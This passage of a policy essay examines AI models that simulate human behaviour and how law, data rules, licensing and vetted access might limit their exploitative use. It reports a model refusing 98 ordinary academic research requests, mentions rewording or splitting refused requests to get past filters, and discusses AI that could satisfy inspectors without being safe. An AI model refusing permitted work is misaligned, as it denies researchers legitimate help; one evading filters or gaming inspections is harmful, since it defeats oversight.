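The Commission has also had trouble writing more specific rules. A rule it adopted in 2024 would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 on procedural grounds, because the Commission had skipped a required economic analysis.

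Since November 2025 New York has required most businesses that use personal data to personalise prices to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Retailers argued that the requirement violated their freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed their case. Lawmakers in other states have introduced bills that would ban some forms of personalised pricing. The EU has had a similar disclosure requirement since 2022.

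Customers as different as Ann and Cara in the earlier example would see the same sentence in a notice of this kind, and Cara would not learn from it that she overestimates what the product is worth. The notice might still prompt her to check a rival's price, though labels made no significant difference when a chatbot promoted sponsored books.

The most detailed American restriction on the data used to build behavioural models is a national security measure. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 forbids Americans to sell bulk sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to companies and people with close ties to them. What counts as bulk depends on the type of data. The ban covers precise locations for more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial data about more than 10,000 people, even if the names are removed. Sales to buyers in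 other foreign countries require a contract that forbids resale to these six.

One of the rule's examples concerns an online gambling company that uses an algorithm to find impulsive users and target them with advertisements. The rule forbids a scheme to license the algorithm so that a company in one of the six countries can extract the personal data used to train it, but it doesn't stop the gambling company from targeting its impulsive customers.

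### Small losses and missing proof

Suppose a retailer's timed offers cost two million people €4 each, or €8 million in total. Article 5 probably doesn't apply, because the European Commission considers the number of people affected when it assesses harm but also says that the effect on each individual must be significant. Ordinary EU consumer law has no such threshold, and neither does the American test of unfairness, under which a small harm to many people can be substantial. Authorities could use those laws instead if they noticed the losses, but few victims would bother to report losing €4.

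They would also have to show that the prediction made a difference. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 customers buy when an offer arrives at a random time, and 26 do when it arrives at the predicted moment. The timing produced six extra sales, but nobody can tell which six of the 26 buyers would not have bought otherwise, so the chance that it caused any one buyer's purchase is about 23%. A customer who sued would normally have to show that the chance was above 50%, and would lose, even though the timing increased sales across the group.

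A regulator can rely on the group result because Article 5 requires only a plausible link and a likely effect. But to measure that effect, the regulator needs to compare the model's offers with randomly timed ones. Sales records alone aren't enough, since a good model also picks moments when people would have bought anyway. The company may have run such a trial to find out whether its software was worth the money, and may be the only one that has seen the results. If it never ran one, it would be harder to prosecute.

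### When the government is the exploiter

Consumer law protects people from businesses, so it does little about an exploitative government. A welfare office could, for example, predict which claimants would give up if asked for one more document, and ask only those people for it to save money. This would obstruct people much as the streaming service's six-step cancellation does, except that it would keep them from getting benefits rather than from leaving, and the people harmed would be poorer.

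Article 5 applies to public bodies, and this office might well break point (b), because it exploits poverty and losing a benefit can cause serious harm. But each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, and the investigating authority may belong to the same state as the office. The maximum fine for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

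Article 5(1)(a) and (b) also cover only harm that results from a person's own distorted behaviour. A government could use simulations of immigrants' reactions to find the harshest workable deportation strategy without manipulating any of them into a bad decision. Other laws may restrict what the government does next, but the ban on manipulation would not.

The US Federal Trade Commission has no power over government agencies. The Justice Department's rule keeps bulk data from six foreign governments but exempts the official business of the US government, whose agencies have bought location data and other personal information from commercial brokers for years.

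## Controlling who can use a behavioural model

Most of these laws limit what people may do with a prediction. Another approach is to limit who can make one, by withholding data, keeping models private, screening requests or checking how people use the predictions. Its effectiveness would depend on who can already predict people's behaviour without permission.

### Who can predict people now

Large platforms have the least need of a better behavioural model, because they can experiment on their own users. Suppose 2% of a website's visitors buy something, and a new page would raise that to 2.1%. If p is the average of the two rates and δ the difference between them, the number of visitors who must see each page to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards is about

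$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^{2}}=\frac{16\times 0.0205\times 0.9795}{0.001^{2}}\approx 321{,}000.$$

A site with a million visitors a day can run this test in a day, while a shop with 1,000 would need 21 months, so the shop has much more use for a model that can predict the result. Better models would help small sellers, small public agencies and fraudsters catch up with the large platforms, and restricting the models would protect the platforms' lead.

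Simulation companies sell such guesses. The best funded is probably Simile, which raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's digital twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. The company says it wants to model all eight billion people. It claims accuracy of 85% to 99%, but such figures mean little without a baseline.

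Its rival Aaru builds simulated populations quickly by using public and licensed data instead of long interviews, according to Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry. Aaru's customers include McDonald's and the accounting firm EY. It got the 2024 US election wrong, and Huxiu notes that the industry has no common standard for testing predictions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* that Aaru's cofounder Ned Koh tells clients "Do not trust our model" because he thinks its results are proof enough.

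Much smaller firms can enter this market. Ramos's *An Oklahoma consulting firm is selling an AI tool* (2026) describes a local consultancy building what it calls the "Brains of Oklahomans", a market research tool that campaigns could also use. Political parties have also become interested in focus groups of simulated voters, the subject of Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026).

Governments hold tax, benefit and health records that no company can match, but they can't easily experiment with a tax system. They could therefore gain more than anyone from a model that still predicts behaviour when the rules change, whether they want to help people or control them. Researchers mainly gain cheap pilot studies. Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behavioral Science*, put the cost of a simulated interview at pennies and add that researchers could simulate people who are hard to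 interview, such as political elites. A lobbyist could use the same method to practise persuading a particular minister.

When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, anyone can download the model. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents an open-weight model that runs on a laptop.

### Data and consent

The earliest place to intervene is data collection. Park and colleagues asked each person for consent before the interview, according to the latest version of their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). But someone who agrees to a two-hour interview can't know what researchers will later ask the model built from it. This problem is more pressing in commercial interviews. Outset, a company valued at $800 million, uses AI to interview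 consumers. *The absence of human can sometimes be a feature, not a bug* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people sometimes tell Outset's AI interviewer things they wouldn't tell their best friend.

Consent to an interview should therefore not count as consent to being simulated. A separate agreement could specify who may question the twin, on what subjects and until when. Those limits would be fairly easy to enforce if the twin is a transcript pasted into a language model, because deleting the transcript ends the simulation. It is much harder to remove one person's answers from a model that has been trained on them.

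Some of the people whose data was used to train Chiron had no realistic chance to agree to that use. Ye and colleagues used blog posts that other researchers had collected by 2006, tweets labelled with their writers' mental-health conditions, and 56 records from myPersonality, a Facebook quiz project whose founders stopped sharing its data in 2018. Once other researchers have copies of a dataset, its owners can't easily withdraw it.

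Consent also protects people from only some predictions. A thousand volunteers can supply enough data to estimate how a million other people will respond on average, and none of the million can prevent this by refusing to take part. Ye and colleagues designed Chiron's population training to work without volunteers' individual answers because privacy rules and institutional limits make these hard to get. Stricter data rules would hinder researchers like them but do little to stop a seller who only needs to know how customers behave as a group.

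### Keeping knowledge of people out of AI

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany, a law professor, proposes a different restriction on data. He wants lawmakers to ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from the training data of AI models. The ban would cover work on framing, loss aversion, present bias and anchoring, among other things. He calls such limits "datarails", as opposed to the guardrails that restrict a model's answers. His main argument is that developers can't foresee every way a user might get round a guardrail, but they can inspect a dataset before training.

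To enforce the ban, AI companies would document what they had removed and submit random samples of their data for inspection. Governments would try to extract forbidden knowledge from finished models, and would pay outsiders who managed to do so. Skladany would allow exceptions for specialised medical and educational systems, provided they were kept apart from other AI.

Filtering training data can keep a narrow subject out of a language model. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model lost little general ability, and extensive attempts to retrain it did not restore the missing knowledge. However, it could still use that information when somebody supplied it in a prompt. Users could get around a filter on behavioural science in the same way, because textbooks on behavioural economics are easy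 to find.

A larger problem is that models can learn the behaviour without the research. Novels, complaints to customer service and arguments on forums all contain evidence of how people respond to pressure, flattery and deadlines. In work by Dezfouli and colleagues, an artificial opponent learned to steer people by using records of their choices in a simple game, without reading anything. Skladany accepts that AI might rediscover human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but he doesn't think this justifies doing nothing. That would be a good reply if the ban had few drawbacks, but a model that knew nothing about present bias would also be worse at explaining to someone why a free trial might cost them money.

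There is also little evidence that the literature makes models more manipulative. Sabour and colleagues found that a chatbot given a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics influenced people no more than one given only the hidden aim. This result is inconclusive because both chatbots' training data probably already included those tactics. A better test would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the research, then compare how well each steers people.

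In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked whether developers could build advanced AI that doesn't model people at all. Such a system would be less able to manipulate people, and its work would be easier to check. For example, if an AI that knows nothing about inspectors designs a bridge, the inspectors' approval is good evidence that the bridge is safe. Their approval is weaker evidence if the AI can predict what they look for, because it may have found a design that satisfies them without being safe.

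Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding human models is difficult. Much of what people want from AI depends on understanding people, and a system can learn about them indirectly from almost anything they have made. Language models train on human writing, so they are about as far from the proposal as possible. Avoiding human models may still suit software for tasks such as designing materials, but it can't make a behavioural model safe, because predicting people is such a model's only purpose.

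### Releasing the weights

Developers can also keep a finished model to themselves, but Centaur's developers shared theirs on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Its page there gives the few lines of code needed to run it on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Centaur builds on Llama 3.1, so it comes under Meta's licence, which forbids uses such as fraud. The licence also requires the largest platforms, those of companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out, to get Meta's permission. A smaller company, such as a betting firm, can use Centaur without asking Meta.

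Ye and colleagues write that Chiron is "built for scientific research only". They rule out covert surveillance, unauthorised profiling, and automated decisions about jobs, credit or insurance. The paper's first page links to the code, the model and the data. The paper's restrictions don't bind anyone who downloads the model unless the licence repeats them. Even a licence is hard to enforce against a company that runs the model on its own computers, because nobody else can see what the company asks it.

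Developers could at least find out who is downloading a model. The makers of KRONOS, a biomedical model also on Hugging Face, require users to share their contact details and apply from an institutional email address. They permit only non-commercial academic research, and also ban commercial use of any model trained on KRONOS's outputs. Similar rules for behavioural models would keep out casual misusers and leave a record of the others. They would also exclude small charities and journalists without a university address, and would fail as soon as one approved user leaked the file.

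Closed weights also make it harder for scientists to check a model. Because Centaur was public, psychologists could give it a memory test and altered instructions, and show where it failed. Customers of a private simulation company have to rely much more on what the company tells them. Open weights also let a hospital or an ordinary person run a model on private records without sending those records to anyone.

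Withholding Centaur now would achieve little. Binz and colleagues trained it cheaply and their dataset is public, so others could train a similar model. The important decision was to publish the data and the model together, which nobody can reverse.

### Screening questions and answers

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide which questions to answer. Park and colleagues designed two levels of access to their simulated Americans. Anyone could get combined results on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers who wanted individual responses to new questions had to go through a review, because those responses might reveal what someone had said in an interview.

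Deciding in advance which questions a system will answer matters as well as reporting only group results. Suppose a system answers any question about any group of at least 90 people. A user asks what share of 100 people would say yes to something and gets 62%. The same question about 99 of them gives 61.6%. The first group contains 62 people who would say yes and the second contains 61, so the person left out would say yes. The operator can guard against this by adding small random errors to the answers or refusing questions about groups that overlap too much, but both make the system less useful to honest researchers.

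Even perfect protection of individuals would not prevent exploitation. The streaming service that made people click through six screens only needed to know how many would give up. The service and a consumer protection agency would both ask, "How many people would complete each version of this process?", so reviewers who see only the question can't tell which of them asked it.

Filters on answers have the same difficulty. When Ye and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate participants in published experiments, it refused 98 requests in a test that called for 4,277 simulated participants. These were ordinary academic studies, so the researchers lost data and the refusals protected nobody. Someone with worse intentions could reword a refused request or split it into harmless-looking parts.

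The last opportunity for control comes when somebody uses a prediction on real people. An inspector can then ask what the software maximises, which messages it sent and who received them. Inspection is most informative at this stage because it is the only one at which inspectors can examine the objective, V in the earlier notation. It is also most expensive at this stage, since inspectors need access to a company's internal records, and honest companies have to keep records they might not otherwise need. The inspection fails if the company hides a second set of software or describes its objective in terms as vague as "customer engagement".

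### What general-purpose models can already do

General-purpose language models can do much of the same work as specialised models, which is a difficulty for all controls on the specialised ones. They predicted the direction of experimental effects only somewhat less accurately than Chiron. They also came close to the European model on one test and beat it on another. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports that the European model predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, against 82.9% and 80.9% for two models available through their providers' servers. On new questions it did worse than both, as about 4.7% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the others.

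A marketing department that wants to know which of two messages will work better would therefore lose little if Chiron disappeared, and a sales chatbot would not need Chiron at all. The department would lose more if it needed to know the size of an effect, where Chiron's advantage was much larger, or if it wanted to predict individuals. For individuals, though, the company's own customer records probably matter more than the choice of model.

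This weakens the case for restricting specialised models, but it suggests restricting the scarce resources, which are detailed personal records and the ability to run secret experiments on large numbers of people. It also means the rules AI companies set for their general-purpose models matter more than the terms on which academics release behavioural ones.

### Developers' rules on manipulation

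AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, which it tested on about 10,000 people, had not reached the threshold.

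OpenAI had moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The framework now concentrates on severe harms, such as the death or serious injury of thousands of people. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

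OpenAI reasonably argues that persuasion differs from a biological weapon because its harms usually build up slowly and a company can respond as they appear. But the company has to notice the harms first, and a misuse investigation is more likely to find a network of fake accounts than a shop whose chatbot talks people into slightly worse purchases.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess if they sign. The definition covers attempts to use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Meta declined to sign, but Google and OpenAI did, so OpenAI has to assess a risk under the code that its own framework no longer tracks.

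These rules differ in what counts as harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, when a model tries to bypass someone's judgement, from harm in the outcome, when the person ends up worse off. They note that the AI Act and the code of practice define manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue for measuring both, because before a release a developer can observe a model's attempts much more reliably than their consequences. They also point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which rules that cover only severe harm could miss.

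None of these rules fits a model like Centaur well. The code's section on such risks applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each word fragment in the training data. For the Llama model underneath Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion fragments, this gives

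$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})\approx 6\times10^{24},$$

which is below the limit, and Centaur's brief fine-tuning hardly changes it. The manipulation tests also look for a model that influences people in conversation. A model that only tells a marketing department which message to send would pass, even if the message did serious harm.

### Vetted access, and where the cybersecurity comparison fails

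A developer can give different users different levels of access to a model, rather than releasing it to everyone or no one. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available but has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A bank can use such a model to find flaws in its own software before a criminal does.

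Ben, Rahav and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework*, apply the idea to human weaknesses. They work for Charm Security, a company that sells protection against scams, and they model their catalogue on the public list of software flaws that security teams around the world share. The catalogue has four levels of access:

| Content | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Overall severity scores | Anyone may cite them |
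| Patterns of attack, such as a caller who pretends to be a police officer | Registered researchers and defenders |
| Profiles of people at risk | Vetted banks, phone companies, victim support groups and police |
| Full scripts for interrupting a scam | Partners that use them |

The profiles need more protection than the attack patterns, because criminals already know their own methods. A fraudster could use a profile such as "Social Isolation with Authority Bias" to choose whom to call, just as a bank could use it to decide whom to protect. Vetted users must keep logs and may not use the profiles to set prices, refuse credit or make other decisions against a person. Those who break the rules lose access, and the operator promises an annual report on confirmed misuse.

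Giving defenders a head start achieves less with behavioural models than it does in cybersecurity. When a company fixes a software flaw and its customers install the update, knowledge of the flaw loses most of its value to attackers. Human weaknesses such as inertia have no equivalent fix, so a catalogue of them stays useful to exploiters for as long as people have them.

Vetting is also harder. A security firm can often prove that it owns the system it wants to test, or has the owner's permission, but nobody owns the customers whose behaviour a company wants to predict. Most people who break into computers are breaking the law, but many of those who profit from customers' mistakes are registered businesses with lawyers and compliance departments. They would probably pass a background check more easily than a small victims' charity. Some organisations both protect customers and profit from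 their mistakes, like a bank that protects its customers from scams and also sells them credit cards.

Vetting an organisation is not enough to control how it uses a behavioural model. The permission has to cover a particular use, and someone has to check afterwards that the organisation kept to it.

### Tools that defend the person

Some of the best uses of a behavioural model would protect the people it predicts. Ben and colleagues describe software that follows a suspicious conversation, strips out names and account numbers, and estimates how strongly the victim's emotions have taken over. If the person is calm, it gives a plain warning, for example that the police never ask for wire transfers. If the person is more agitated, it imposes a 30-second delay and suggests calling someone they trust. If the person is panicking, it avoids contradicting them, matches their emotional tone, and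 gradually leads them towards checking the story.

The last of these responses itself steers someone whose judgement is impaired, and on Klenk's account it could count as manipulation. Most people would probably accept it to protect their savings, especially if they had agreed to it in advance. It is less clear whether it works. Ben and colleagues say they still have to test the scripts, and that the thresholds between the three levels are only illustrative.

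A regulator could also use simulated customers to test companies. It might send 10,000 of them through a cancellation process and investigate if too many gave up. But today's simulated people are often too rational for this. One that reads every screen carefully would find the cancel option that a tired person misses, and the regulator would conclude that the process was fine. Regulators need models that make human mistakes, as do companies that want to exploit customers. Strict limits on such models could therefore leave regulators with worse tools than the companies they inspect, since a company can watch its real customers.

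### Conditions for simulating the public

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for governments that want to base policy on simulations. The preconditions focus on who takes part in a simulation and who is accountable for it, not on who owns the software.

They want the people affected to participate, which means helping to choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model. They distinguish this from consultation, where an agency shows a community the finished results and asks for comments. Members of the community might know, for instance, that people miss appointments because the bus doesn't run on Fridays, when the modellers would have assumed they forgot.

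The authors also want a named person or body to be responsible for each important choice, because otherwise the developer, the agency and the minister can blame one another. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected should have a formal way to challenge both the model and its use. Developers would publish and update reports on who built a simulation, how they tested it and where it had succeeded or failed.

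The third precondition concerns marginalised groups. Models are often said to be less accurate for these groups, and Luo and colleagues argue that better data won't fully solve the problem, because the records used to check a model may themselves reflect discrimination. Suppose a welfare office has wrongly rejected so many claims from one group that people in it have stopped applying. A simulation that predicts few applications from them would match the records, and the office might conclude that they need little help. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that simulations of marginalised groups should not play a significant role in policy unless those groups have helped to produce and check the data. Where this isn't possible, the agency should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently.

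Leaving a group out of a simulation can also harm it, because the agency will still make a policy that affects it. If officials guess how the group will behave, their guess may contain the same prejudice as the simulation, with no record of it. It is also unclear who can speak for a large and divided community, or whether the community could veto a simulation. Participation takes months, which removes much of the speed that makes simulation attractive.

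Luo and colleagues think voluntary rules could work because governments adopt such tools slowly and there are still few developers. That may hold for legislation, but it is less convincing for companies like Simile and Aaru, which already have large corporate clients. A government looking for the harshest way to deport people would also not agree to voluntary rules.

### Two requests for access

Suppose a public body hosts a good behavioural model and receives two applications to use it. A pensions agency wants to choose a default contribution rate and a reminder letter. A betting firm wants to predict which former customers will return if they get a free bet, and to choose when to send it.

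The body should refuse the betting firm's request, since some of the people most likely to return will be those who stopped because they had a problem. The firm then applies again, to find current customers who may be gambling harmfully so that it can help them. This aim is worthwhile, and British operators already pursue it. The table sets out conditions that might make each project acceptable.

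| | Pensions agency | Betting firm's second request |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose a default and a letter | Offer help to people at risk |
| Data | Totals by age and income | Individual betting records |
| Permitted queries | Groups of at least 1,000 members | None; the public body runs the model itself |
| Independent test | Randomised trial of the options | Randomised trial of the offers of help |
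| Log | All forecasts, including those for rejected options | The same, plus every promotion the firm sends |
| Publication | Forecasts before the trial, results after it | Share of promotions that reach people at risk |
| Redress | Members can reverse the default and recover contributions | Customers can reclaim losses after a forbidden promotion |

The pensions agency doesn't need to predict individuals, so it has no reason to supply anyone's record. Its main risk is that the model is wrong. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors (2026)* compares simulated people's attitudes to retirement with real participants' answers, which is a useful check but doesn't test whether the model can predict how much people save. The agency should use the model to predict how much money will be left in members' accounts years later, because enrolment figures made automatic enrolment look far more effective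 than it was. It should also involve low-paid and part-time members from the start, since a default that suits the average member may leave them short of cash. A log of rejected options would show whether the agency had passed over a better default because it cost the government more.

An accurate model is dangerous if the betting firm can see its results, because the people it identifies as at risk are also profitable customers. The firm could use the list to help them or to profit from them, and it could train its own model to imitate the labels before deleting the list. The public body therefore runs the model itself, and an independent support service contacts the people identified without telling the firm who they are.

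That creates a problem for the promotions, because the firm can't stop sending free bets to people it can't identify. The public body could remove the people at risk from each mailing list before it goes out, along with some randomly chosen customers so that the firm can't learn much from who is missing. The published figures would show whether this worked. If the model classes 5% of customers as at risk, they would receive about 5% of promotions sent at random. A figure near zero would mean that the filter was working, while 12% would mean that the firm was bypassing it and that its software was disproportionately selecting the people most likely to be harmed, whether or not anyone had intended this.

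If the firm finds these conditions too much trouble, it can download a model or use an ordinary predictive one, as Sky Bet's suppliers did years before Chiron existed. Refusing it access would therefore protect its customers only a little. A gambling regulator has more power, because the firm can't operate in Britain without a licence. British licence conditions already forbid marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm, whichever model the firm uses, but each firm decides what counts as a strong sign.
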